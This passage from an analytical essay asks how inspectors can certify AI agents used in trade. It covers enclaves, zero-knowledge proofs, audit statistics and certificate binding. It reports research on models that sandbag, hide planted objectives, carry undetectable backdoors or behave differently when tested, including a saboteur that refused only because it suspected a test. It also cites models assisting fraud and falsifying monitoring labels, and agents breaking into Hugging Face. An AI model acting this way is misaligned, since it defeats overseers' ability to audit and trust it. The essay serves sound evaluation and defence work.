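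The GPU also ran the uncompressed model, which probably explains much of its better score. An owner who wants a certificate for the full model may not want a weaker copy tested, and a counterpart shouldn't assume that the two behave alike. The design includes an optional step in which an enclave compresses the model and certifies that the small version came from the large one, but this doesn't prove that the small version is equally reliable.

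### Enclaves with graphics processors

More recent hardware removes most of this overhead. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two open models on an NVIDIA H100, a GPU that supports enclaves, with the protection on and off. With it on, total output fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second for the smaller model (about 15%) and from 994 to 820 for the larger one (about 17%). If the machine rents for the same price in both modes, each token costs 18% to 21% more. Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first word of a reply. Overhead of this size hardly matters for an occasional inspection, though the tests covered only one GPU and had one security feature (Secure Boot) turned off.

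Trask and colleagues used the same kind of GPU for what they describe as the first test to keep a company's proprietary model secret from the tester and the tester's questions secret from the company. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, tested it with questions that no model had processed before, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test. The non-profit OpenMined wrote the software, as it had for a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute. That earlier trial used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

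Each side also had code it didn't want to show. The plan was for each side to black out parts of its code, while software checked that the hidden parts called only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out. An inspector could then accept code she couldn't read. The pilot did not fully achieve this, because some of Google's code used proprietary functions that nobody could inspect or put on the list. AVERI agreed to go ahead anyway. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system exactly, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

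This last shortcoming matters most because Google both owned the model and provided the cloud service. AVERI wanted to hide its questions from Google, but had to rely partly on Google's word that they were hidden. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and plan to revisit them. They also found that legal agreements and code review, which took people's time, were a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

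The pilot protected the questions, but AVERI only sent prompts and graded the answers, which it could have done with query access alone. An enclave can also run tests that examine a model's internals. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave hosting, describes a design for such grey-box tests by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. In this design, the inspector supplies the test, the developer supplies the weights, and only the agreed results leave the enclave.

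### Proofs about a model's answers

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A common illustration has a colour-blind man holding a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to him. His friend says they differ. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, brings them out and asks her whether he swapped them. If she couldn't tell them apart, she would guess right half the time, and get 20 in a row right only about once in a million attempts. He ends up convinced the balls differ, but still doesn't know which one is red.

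For an AI model, the method works roughly as follows. The owner publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The owner then runs the model on the inspector's test order and returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The owner can't secretly use a better model for the test, and the inspector learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answers reveal. Neither side has to trust a hardware maker, but both rely on the mathematics and on whoever wrote the software that implements it.

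The main obstacle is the amount of computation a proof takes. Someone has to express the whole computation as a circuit, a fixed network of elementary operations, and a larger circuit takes more work to prove. A language model needs billions of these operations for every word. Schnabl and colleagues describe one such system, zkML, as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach.

Even if these proofs took little computation, they would suit only part of an inspection. In the basic arrangement, the owner runs the model and so sees the test questions. The proof covers only the answers, so the inspector still has black-box access, with more assurance that the answers are genuine. She still has to write a good test, and a proof about the model's arithmetic can't show that the customs documents arrived.

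### An AI inspector that is erased

The owner might worry less about leaks if the inspector were a program that forgot everything afterwards. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose using a language model as the trusted third party. The two sides agree on the model, its exact prompt, what each side may input and what the model may output. The model reads the private material, gives one of the permitted answers and is reset. They also describe an extreme version in which the model is built into a chip. The parties X-ray the chip to check it against the blueprints, keep it in a cage that blocks radio signals, and switch it off after each use to clear its memory.

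For the supplier, the prompt might be: "Do these instructions ever tell the agent to keep a customer's money without delivering? Answer yes or no." The model can read pages of untidy text, which is very hard with a conventional cryptographic protocol. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit. But the wholesaler found the supplier's lowest price from seven such answers, so the two sides should also fix the question and the number of times anyone may ask it.

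Without special chips, the model would run in an enclave, and the parties would again have to trust the enclave's maker. Shumailov and colleagues warn that the H100 GPU has no mechanism to keep data in its own memory confidential or to guarantee that no data remains after use, so the operator has to isolate the machine and turn it off and on again.

The parties also have to trust the AI inspector's judgement. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that its guarantees are heuristic, whereas cryptographic methods come with proofs. Ordinary mistakes may be tolerable. In the wholesaler's market, the inspector could pass almost two-thirds of the unreliable suppliers before trade stopped being worthwhile. But an owner can write an agent's instructions to mislead the inspector, and once one cheat finds wording that works, others can copy it. If every unreliable supplier passed this way, the wholesaler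 would again lose money on average. A false-pass rate measured on agents that weren't trying to fool the inspector would not reflect this risk.

For full attestation, the parties need an inspector model whose weights and software they can check, which in practice means an open one. But an owner can download an open model and try thousands of wordings in private until one passes. A secret model would be harder to fool, but the parties would have to trust its supplier. Erasing the inspector also removes any notes on how it reached its answer. If the model is open, the owner can rerun it on the owner's instructions to see what went wrong, but the wholesaler can't because it never had those instructions.

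### What the supplier could use

A supplier that runs an open model on its own machines could put the whole agent in an enclave and have it tested there for a modest extra cost. If the supplier rents its model, it could still have an AI inspector read the agent's instructions in an enclave, but the test orders would pass through the model developer's servers, where the developer could read them. To keep the orders private too, the developer would have to put its weights in the enclave, as Google did for AVERI after a good deal of legal work and code review. No developer is likely to do that for a small customs business, so the supplier's inspector will probably have to work under a non-disclosure agreement for some time.

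## Which properties of an agent can an inspector credibly certify?

Suppose the customs supplier lets an inspector examine its agent under a non-disclosure agreement. She then has to decide what to certify. The wholesaler would like her to write that the agent is honest and will deliver. She can check some parts of that claim almost completely and estimate others, but a few have no reliable test yet.

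The table ranks six properties by how firmly an inspector can certify them, starting with the firmest. For each, it gives a sentence she could sign and a similar one she could not.

| Property | She could sign | She could not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Model and instructions loaded | "At 09:00 on 3 March, the enclave holding this key was running the model and instructions with these hashes." | "The supplier always uses this model." |
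| Limits enforced outside the model | "An escrow firm holds each payment until the customs office accepts the documents." | "Dealing with this agent cannot cost you more than 100." |
| Measured performance | "The agent completed all 300 test orders, which I drew at random from last year's furniture imports." | "The agent will complete your order." |
| Dispositions | "In 200 simulated disputes of the kinds listed, the agent made no false statement about its deliveries." | "The agent is honest." |
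| Absence of hidden objectives and backdoors | "I searched for hidden objectives for 80 hours with the methods listed and found none." | "The agent has no hidden objectives." |
| Conduct among other agents | "In 500 simulated auctions against these four agents, I found no sign of price-fixing." | "The agent will not collude." |

### What is loaded, and what limits it

An inspector can state which model and instructions an enclave has loaded without evaluating them. She compares hashes and relies on the chip's maker for the remote attestation. If the supplier rents its model, she can hash the instructions but has to rely on the developer's statement about the weights. Her statement covers one moment and doesn't tell the wholesaler whether the documents will arrive. It is useful because it identifies the agent that the rest of the certificate describes.

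A limit is nearly as firm if something other than the model enforces it. If the model is merely instructed never to spend more than 100, a cleverly worded message may get it to ignore the instruction. If the card issuer declines every payment above 100, the limit holds whatever the model outputs. To check such a limit, the inspector reads the issuer's settings, finds out who can change them, and tries to put through a payment of 101. A single refusal is good evidence because the issuer's software compares two numbers the same way every time, whereas a language model that refused once might have complied with a different wording.

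She still can't promise that the wholesaler will never lose more than 100. An agent capped at 100 per payment can make fifty payments. It can also pass on the wholesaler's shipping plans, or file a false customs declaration for which the wholesaler is later fined. To promise a limit on the total loss, she would need a complete list of the ways the agent could lose the wholesaler money.

It also matters whom a limit protects. A cap on the supplier's card protects the supplier. The wholesaler pays in advance, so it needs something like escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the documents arrive.

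### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose the inspector runs 300 test orders and the agent delivers on all of them. The wholesaler wants to know how often the agent fails. If it fails each order independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean orders in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The inspector looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

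because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 orders this upper bound is 1%. If the true failure rate were any higher, fewer than one such test in twenty would come out clean. The agent may be far better than the bound, but 300 orders can't show it.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures at that rate, with a million transactions a day |
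|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

An agent that thousands of firms use might handle a million orders a day, which the customs supplier never will. At that volume, about 30,000 trials without a failure would not rule out 100 failures a day, or 36,500 a year.

A person who spends two minutes checking each order needs 1,000 hours to check 30,000. If the agent fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the inspector needs roughly 47,000 trials to get back to 1 in 10,000. The trials would not be independent if, to save effort, she wrote only 300 orders and changed the names and quantities to make a hundred versions of each. An agent that handles one version will probably handle the other ninety-nine, so she may learn little more than she would from 300 trials.

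The bound also applies only to orders like the ones in the test. Suppose she tested only furniture imports, but 2% of the agent's real orders are for medicines, and it fails on one in twenty of those. The medicine orders alone cause 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 failures per order, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the bound she got from 30,000 clean trials. An attacker can raise the failure rate further by searching for an order on which the agent fails and sending it repeatedly.

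The trials are also not a fair sample if a model behaves differently once it recognises that it is being tested. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) call this a growing concern as models become more capable.

A certificate for measured performance should describe the test in enough detail for a counterpart to judge whether its own order resembles the test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions that every finding depends on, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

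### Honesty and other dispositions

A claim that an agent is honest covers more than a claim about its deliveries, because it includes situations nobody has tested. An honest agent would admit that a shipment is late even when a lie would keep the customer. The inspector can stage some of these situations, but has to assume that the agent would behave similarly in the rest.

AI developers already run such tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house tests on the other's public models, looking for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. The tests took place in simulated settings with some safeguards outside the models switched off, so they assessed the models, not the products that customers use.

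The result of a test like this depends heavily on how the tester sets it up. Slater and colleagues measured this with Petri, a tool in which one AI model (the auditor) invents a scenario and plays everyone in it, the target model responds, and other models score the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. They studied reward hacking, here meaning cheating to "complete" an impossible coding task. They used four pairings of auditor and target, with about 20 runs for each pairing and set-up.

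When Slater and colleagues gave the auditor a real codebase to draw on, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. When they gave it transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour on a related benchmark, the score rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of this rise also appeared when the auditor got only the abstract of the paper describing the benchmark. The targets were the same throughout, so two inspectors could accurately certify scores of 1.7 and 6.1 for the same model. Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful requests, so not every disposition is this sensitive, but an inspector would not know in advance which ones are.

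A bad result is more informative than a good one. If an agent lies in a realistic dispute, the inspector can certify that it lied, but a good result is not comparable evidence that it never lies. The wholesaler has good reason to be careful with current models. Case studies published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in July 2026 describe leading models from several developers assisting fraud, sabotaging code and falsifying labels used to monitor AI systems.

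### Searching for hidden objectives

A model may also have an objective, acquired in training, that questioning does not reveal. A customs agent, for instance, might steer business towards one carrier. To test whether inspectors could discover such an objective, researchers run auditing games, in which they plant an objective in a model and have people who don't know what it is search for it.

In the best-known test of whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it, then gave it to four teams of researchers (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective.

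Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an AI agent later played the same game and won 13% of the time on its own, and 42% when the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings. The important tools were interpretability methods, which read the model's internal activity, and a search through its training data. The customs inspector would have neither for a rented model. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the figures may overstate its ability.

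Some later games went much worse for the auditors. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that hide what they can do, which would let a dangerous model pass a safety test. Their red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on purpose, and the other three were innocent but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had flagged all three innocent models and cleared one of the two underperforming models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

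When the researchers trained the models on a single correct example of the test task, every model that had been deliberately underperforming recovered its full ability. Some of the other models also improved, so improvement was not a reliable sign of concealment. But an inspector who only wants to know what a model can do could measure its ability after such training, without determining whether it had concealed anything.

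Auditors do better against models that aren't trying to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but didn't train them to conceal it. A researcher working with an automated auditor separated these three from two innocent models within two hours. On its own, the automated auditor caught one of the three. It had found incriminating behaviour by the other two, but lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of test conversations. The researcher found that evidence by reading the worst-scoring conversations himself.

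In one of those conversations, a saboteur faced pressure to release an AI model without permission. It wrote in its reasoning that the request might be a test and that refusing might win it more freedom to do damage later, and then it refused. An inspector who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the saboteur's favour.

In AuditBench, the largest of these experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring a country's interests or inventing citations. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of its runs using ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue. On the models hardest to audit, it succeeded in 22.2% of runs on average. Access to the models' internals helped less than the best tools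 that worked from the outside.

To get an idea of whether these rates are good enough, suppose the inspector in the customs market still passes 95% of reliable suppliers, and every unreliable one has a hidden objective as hard to find as AuditBench's. With the best tool she misses 42% of the unreliable suppliers, and the wholesaler gains an average of 7.35 per supplier. With conversation alone she misses 64.5%, and the gain falls to 0.60. At the success rate for the hardest models she misses nearly 78%, and a wholesaler who relied on her passes would lose an average of 3.39 per supplier. The 95% is an assumption because every model in AuditBench has a hidden objective, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would accuse an innocent one.

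These success rates could be too high for real inspections, because the investigator knew there was something to find and had ten guesses at what it was. They could also be too low, because it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better. Newer tools have improved on some of these results. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a tool that alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest. With this tool, an investigator found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours in one group of AuditBench models, up from 42% to 44% without it. These models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, which makes them easier to audit than models that learned from examples. Another approach, in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), worked on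 all seven AuditBench models tested, which the researchers had selected from 13 because they clearly showed their planted behaviour.

Nobody knows how closely planted behaviours resemble any hidden behaviours a real model might have. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, argues that current assessments of leading models are less reliable than the developers claim, partly because the models probably detect when they are being tested. An inspector can honestly report what she searched for and how. She should also report how often the same methods find planted objectives, so that the wholesaler can tell how much to trust a search that finds nothing.

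### What the backdoor theorems prove

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour on a particular kind of input. Better tools may not be enough to find one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no practical test can detect one.

Their theorems concern classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes, for example loan applications into approvals and refusals. A dishonest trainer delivers the classifier and keeps a secret key. The key lets him reverse the decision on any application by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from one produced honestly by the same training procedure. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's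 size.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, whatever the training procedure, without an inspector being able to detect it through queries alone. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and underlie most of modern cryptography. The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature on it. If the signature is valid, a hidden mechanism determines the answer, and otherwise the original classifier does. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature, so nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the two versions differ. An inspector with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, which the researchers did not try to disguise.

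The other main theorem covers inspectors who have all the weights and the training data. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as does much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. It applies to random Fourier features, a training method that draws the first layer of weights at random, keeps them fixed, and trains only the output layer. The trainer replaces the random numbers with ones that look random but contain a secret pattern. He can follow the rest of the procedure faithfully, and no efficient algorithm will detect the change. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another simple type of network, under a different hardness assumption.

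The two constructions that hide a backdoor from inspectors with full access both use networks with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call this work a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that networks usually undergo. They did not prove that today's language models contain undetectable backdoors, or that inspectors can never find the cruder ones people plant in practice.

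*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) later extended the result to any training method, including those for language models, if the trainer afterwards scrambles the model with a cryptographic technique called obfuscation. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that this technique is far from practical and that even models without a backdoor would have to contain scrambled circuits.

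Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction works for deep networks, provided that the first layer is random and fixed, the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers within a range. The trainer can then make very different inputs produce almost the same output. An inspector could not reliably tell such a network from an honestly trained one, even with unlimited computing power. They also report that, in the 2022 construction based on lattices, someone without the key can manipulate the classifier more effectively than someone who has it. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing out this weakness.

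*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more reassuring result for a common kind of attack. In these poisoning attacks, the attacker's rule for which inputs trigger the backdoor enters the model only through the labels on its training examples. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn it too by repeating the training. The attacker can't install a rule this way if it is too hard to learn. Experiments on four language models agreed with the theorem. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and an inspector usually has none before something goes wrong. Kaneko also says the proof is about working out the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

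*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can provably weaken or remove backdoors without finding them in some cases, depending on how the correct answers behave. The 2022 paper suggests having someone else supply the random numbers for training and making the trainer prove that he used them. An inspector who supplied the numbers could then make a stronger claim, that the model came from a specified training procedure, on specified data, with those numbers. The proof would take considerably more computation than the training, and a trainer who chose the procedure or the data could still have hidden something in them.

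### Conduct among other agents

An agent's behavior toward other agents is even harder to certify, because it depends on which agents it meets. Tennenholtz's program cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else, so an inspector who tested it only against copies would wrongly report that it always cooperates.

An inspector can't test every combination of agents. A market of 50 has 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three, and its membership keeps changing. Some conduct appears only in groups. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had a message board, which testing any one of them alone would not have revealed. Cooperation may also be a problem, since Duclaux and colleagues warned that agents able to read one another could use this ability to collude. The inspector can run simulated markets with named participants and report what happened,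 but she has little basis for predicting how an agent will behave with others it wasn't tested with.

### Certifying the limits around an agent

An inspector might do best to certify only an agent's limits, since the evidence for these is so much better than the evidence for its character. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes something close to this for AI agents that act inside a person's account on a platform, for example to shop or book travel. An agent would qualify if the user had explicitly authorised it and could withdraw that permission, if it kept auditable records, and if it stayed within limits on traffic and data use. The platform could no longer refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but could still refuse an agent that didn't meet the standard. The paper supports the proposal with an economic model and illustrative simulations, not with evidence from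 real platforms.

Limits can do surprisingly well in the customs market. Suppose the wholesaler pays through escrow at a fee of 2 per order, and a supplier that doesn't deliver costs it another 5 in delay. A reliable supplier then brings a gain of 28 and an unreliable one a loss of 7. With 70% of suppliers reliable and no inspection of their character, the expected gain is

0.70 × 28 − 0.30 × 7 = 17.5.

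That is slightly more than the 16.95 the wholesaler gained from the inspector's verdicts, before paying her. Trade would remain worthwhile as long as more than one supplier in five was reliable. That share would probably rise, since a cheat that can't reach the money has little reason to offer its services. The arrangement also protects against a supplier with a hidden objective or a backdoor, if the only harm the supplier can do is fail to deliver.

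Escrow depends on an event that someone can check, such as the customs office accepting the documents. If the supplier has put the goods in the wrong category, the office may still accept the documents and fine the wholesaler a year later, long after the escrow firm has released the payment.

Now suppose the wholesaler wants the agent to manage its imports for a whole year, choosing the carriers and deciding which shipments can wait. A spending cap and restricted permissions would prevent outright theft, but they would not stop the agent from favouring a carrier that pays the agent's owner a commission, because each choice would be within the limits and have a plausible excuse. The wholesaler needs the agent to act in good faith, which a card issuer's settings cannot specify. Tighter limits would also prevent the agent from dealing sensibly with a port strike or another event nobody had planned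 for. Economists call agreements that leave such gaps incomplete contracts, and Zhang and Xu build their model on the same difficulty, which arises as agents' abilities change, platforms redesign their interfaces, and new security flaws appear.

The objection is correct, but it does not make a certificate of good character more credible. The wholesaler needs such a certificate most in open-ended work, where the inspector has the least evidence for one. A better course is to certify the limits, keep them tight at first, and examine the agent's decisions afterwards. If the agent sent 70 of 100 shipments with the same carrier, and a cheaper one was available for 60 of those, the inspector can report that. By then the wholesaler has paid too much for 60 shipments, but it can choose another agent before the next hundred.

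## Is the agent at the other end still the one that was inspected?

A certificate describes the agent as it was when the inspector examined it. The wholesaler sends its order and its 100 to whatever software answers at the supplier's address today. That software may be a different agent presenting the certificate (substitution), or the certified agent may have changed since the inspection (staleness).

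Substitution can make an inspection worthless even if the inspector does everything right. Suppose every unreliable supplier in the customs market borrows a good agent for the inspection and switches back to its own afterwards. The inspector passes 95% of good agents, so 665 of the 700 reliable suppliers and 285 of the 300 unreliable ones receive certificates. Of these 950 certified suppliers, 70% are reliable, the same share the wholesaler would have expected without an inspection.

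### Tying a certificate to an agent

The simplest way to link a certificate to the agent at the other end is a cryptographic key. The certificate contains a public key, and before paying, a wholesaler's agent sends a random number for the other side to sign with the matching private key. A valid signature shows that the other side has the private key, but the owner can give that key to any software, including a cheap agent that the inspector never saw. Web certificates work the same way, which is enough for them because they certify only control of a domain name.

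The certificate can also contain a hash of the agent's weights and instructions. The wholesaler then needs somebody to compute the hash of what is running now, and an owner that wants to cheat can report the old one. The hash also misses changes to anything it doesn't include. Tools often run on another firm's computer, so the supplier's tariff lookup can keep its name and address but start returning different answers. Memory is harder to cover because it is supposed to change. If the hash includes memory, the certificate lapses after the first order. Otherwise, the hash will still match even if the agent has stored a note since the inspection saying that new customers can wait.

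Remote attestation deals with the false report, because the chip signs the hash and the wholesaler's random number. The agent's private key also never leaves the secure enclave, so the owner can't lend it. The owner could still keep the certified agent running just to answer these challenges and hand the real orders to another agent. To prevent this, the wholesaler has to encrypt its order so that only the attested agent can open it. Outside services remain a problem because, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out, trusted hardware can show which website data came from, but not that the data is correct.

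| The certificate is tied to | The wholesaler learns | It can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A key | The other side holds the key | A key lent to another agent |
| A hash reported by the owner | The owner claims to run the inspected files | A false report, a changed outside tool, new memory |
| A hash attested by an enclave while dealing | The enclave loaded the inspected files | A changed outside tool, new memory, an order handled elsewhere |

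*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should bind together its operator, address, model or software version, authority over a wallet and permitted tasks, along with evidence of its past behaviour. No single row of the table covers all of these, so a useful certificate would need several bindings.

### Agent Trust Infrastructure

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) combines several of these bindings in a system for agents that work across organisations. Each agent has a key pair, and its identifier is the hash of its public key. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority, which signs a certificate linking the agent's identifier to the organisation and a role. The authority can also record the approved model, the approved tools and a hash of the agent's standing instructions. With every request, the agent sends a signed report of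 what it is running, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the record.

A simulation tested the design against 14 kinds of attack, usually running each one 75 times across five language models. In one, the attacker secretly replaced the agent's model with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without the check on the model, nothing stopped the swap, because the substitute still did the job. With the check, the system stopped every attempt. The key and certificate remained genuine throughout, so a wholesaler that checked only those would have noticed nothing. Checking the instructions raised the failure rate of attempts to tamper with them from 27% to 100%, and checking the tools raised the failure rate of poisoned-tool attacks from 81% to 100%.

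The results are less reassuring for a wholesaler that suspects the supplier itself. The reports come from the computer that runs the calling agent, which the supplier controls, and Nguyen and Husain say they can't detect a false report from a compromised host. The simulation also ran all eight organisations in a single program, so it did not test reports sent between machines whose operators distrust each other. Nguyen and Husain have released a package that sends such reports, but they did not use it to produce their results.

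ATI doesn't check the agent's memory. The simulation checked tools by comparing the names of their software module and function, so a rewritten function with the same name would presumably pass.

This design also has no inspector. The owner's certificate authority decides which model counts as approved, so a supplier that moves to a cheaper model can approve it and issue itself a new record. For the wholesaler's purposes, the inspector should sign the record of what she examined, and the wholesaler should compare the supplier's report with that record.

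### The registries of ERC-8004

ERC-8004, the blockchain standard on which Xiong and colleagues found so many fake reviewers, has no certificate authorities. The first draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), gave each agent a number, a web domain and a blockchain address, and left users to check that the domain belonged to the agent. In a later version, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, the number is a token that the owner can transfer to someone else. The token points to a registration file with the agent's description and addresses. The owner can replace this file at any time, and its standard layout has no field for a hash of the model or instructions.

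Inspectors would use the standard's validation registry. The owner names a validator and submits a request with a link to the material to be checked. The validator responds with a number from 0 to 100 and can attach evidence. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) lists three kinds of validator: enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs, and parties that put up a deposit and run the work again. All three are better suited to checking a finished job than to showing that the agent will do the next job properly.

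The registry stores each answer with the date of its last update, but no expiry date. A validator that learns of a problem can answer the same request again and lower its old score to zero. Otherwise the score stays with the agent's number even when the owner changes the model or sells the token. A counterpart can ask for the average of an agent's scores, filtered by validator or label but not by date. An agent that scored 100 nine times before a model change and 0 once after it would have an average of 90.

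Selling a token can be honest, since the buyer may be taking over the customs business and may run the same agent in the same way. But a different firm is then responsible for the agent, and a buyer could also want the token only for its scores.

Unlike the validation registry, the identity registry is already busy. The survey *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, later extended to September 2026) counted 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains. On one chain, 54 addresses had registered an average of 33.5 agents each, and on another a single address had written all the customer feedback. The survey concludes that the registries certify that a record exists but not that it is meaningful.

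### When the model is rented

The customs supplier probably rents its model, so neither it nor the inspector can hash the weights. The model's developer or a reseller could save money by serving a smaller model or a compressed copy under the same name, and the supplier might not know.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Will Cai and colleagues studied how an outsider could detect that a provider has substituted a different model. The outsider can send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the responses. This works for crude swaps, but it works poorly if the provider uses a compressed copy of the right model, substitutes on only some requests, or recognises the test questions and sends those to the genuine model. Comparing the exact probability the model gives each word is a stronger test, but many commercial services don't reveal these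 probabilities. Cai and colleagues suggest enclaves as a more robust method, which would need the provider's cooperation.

In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared text from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with text generated using the weights Meta had published. The outputs of 11 services followed a measurably different distribution. Compression or a different software setting could explain the difference, so it does not prove cheating.

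An inspector can compare a deployed Llama model with a trusted copy because Llama's weights are public. With a closed model, she can instead keep the answers she collected during the inspection and send the same prompts again later. If the answers have shifted by more than chance would explain, something has changed, though she won't know what.

### What changes after an inspection

Even without any substitution, the agent the wholesaler meets in June may differ from the one that passed inspection in March. The developer may have updated the model, or the owner may have edited the instructions or connected a new tool. The agent has also accumulated memory from every job since, and it may be dealing with other agents that were not around in March. Finally, somebody may have discovered a phrasing that gets past the agent's refund rules, which no hash would reveal because the agent itself may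 be unchanged.

In a well-known early study of how a deployed model changes, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the later version was less likely to work through the problem step by step when asked. The later version was not worse at everything, but an owner whose instructions relied on step-by-step working would have had a worse agent.

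In a more recent case, some of a model's answers got worse without any change to its weights, so a hash of the weights would still have matched. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that three faults in the systems that run its Claude models had lowered the quality of some answers over the previous weeks. One fault sent requests to servers configured for a different purpose, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to one model.

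A fault in a small piece of ordinary software can matter just as much. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent at a Vietnamese bank that screened new customers against a sanctions list. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches because a rule for converting names dropped the accents from Vietnamese letters. The rule was not part of the model's weights or instructions, so if someone had added it after an inspection, a certificate tied only to the weights and instructions would still have looked valid.

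### How long a pass stays good

In the prepayment example, a pass raises the probability that the supplier is reliable to 95.7%, and the wholesaler should pay as long as it is above 76.9%. Suppose passed suppliers turn unreliable at a steady rate *h* per month. After *t* months, the probability that a certified supplier is still reliable is 0.957 × e^(−*ht*). The certificate stops justifying trade when this falls to 0.769:

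*t* = ln(0.957/0.769)/*h* ≈ 0.218/*h*.

| Rate at which passed suppliers turn unreliable | Time until the certificate stops justifying trade |
|---|---|
| 1% a month | 21.8 months |
| 2% a month | 10.9 months |
| 5% a month | 4.4 months |
| 10% a month | 2.2 months |

Most of the benefit disappears well before then. At 2% a month, the wholesaler's expected gain per order falls from 24.4 on the day of the inspection to 10.3 after six months.

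The calculation assumes that the rate is constant, that no supplier becomes reliable again, and that the wholesaler hears nothing about the supplier in the meantime. The first assumption is the weakest. If 200 suppliers rent the same model and its developer releases a bad update, many of them may go wrong on the same day after months without trouble. No expiry date chosen in advance fits that pattern. An owner that intends to cheat can also switch agents the day after the inspection, in which case even a short validity period is too long. Because *h* is unknown for real agents, an inspector who sets an expiry date today is mostly guessing.

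### Short expiry

The web is moving to certificates that expire sooner. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, the body of browser makers and certificate authorities that sets the rules for public web certificates, adopted a schedule for shortening their maximum lifetime. The limit for new certificates fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026, and it will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

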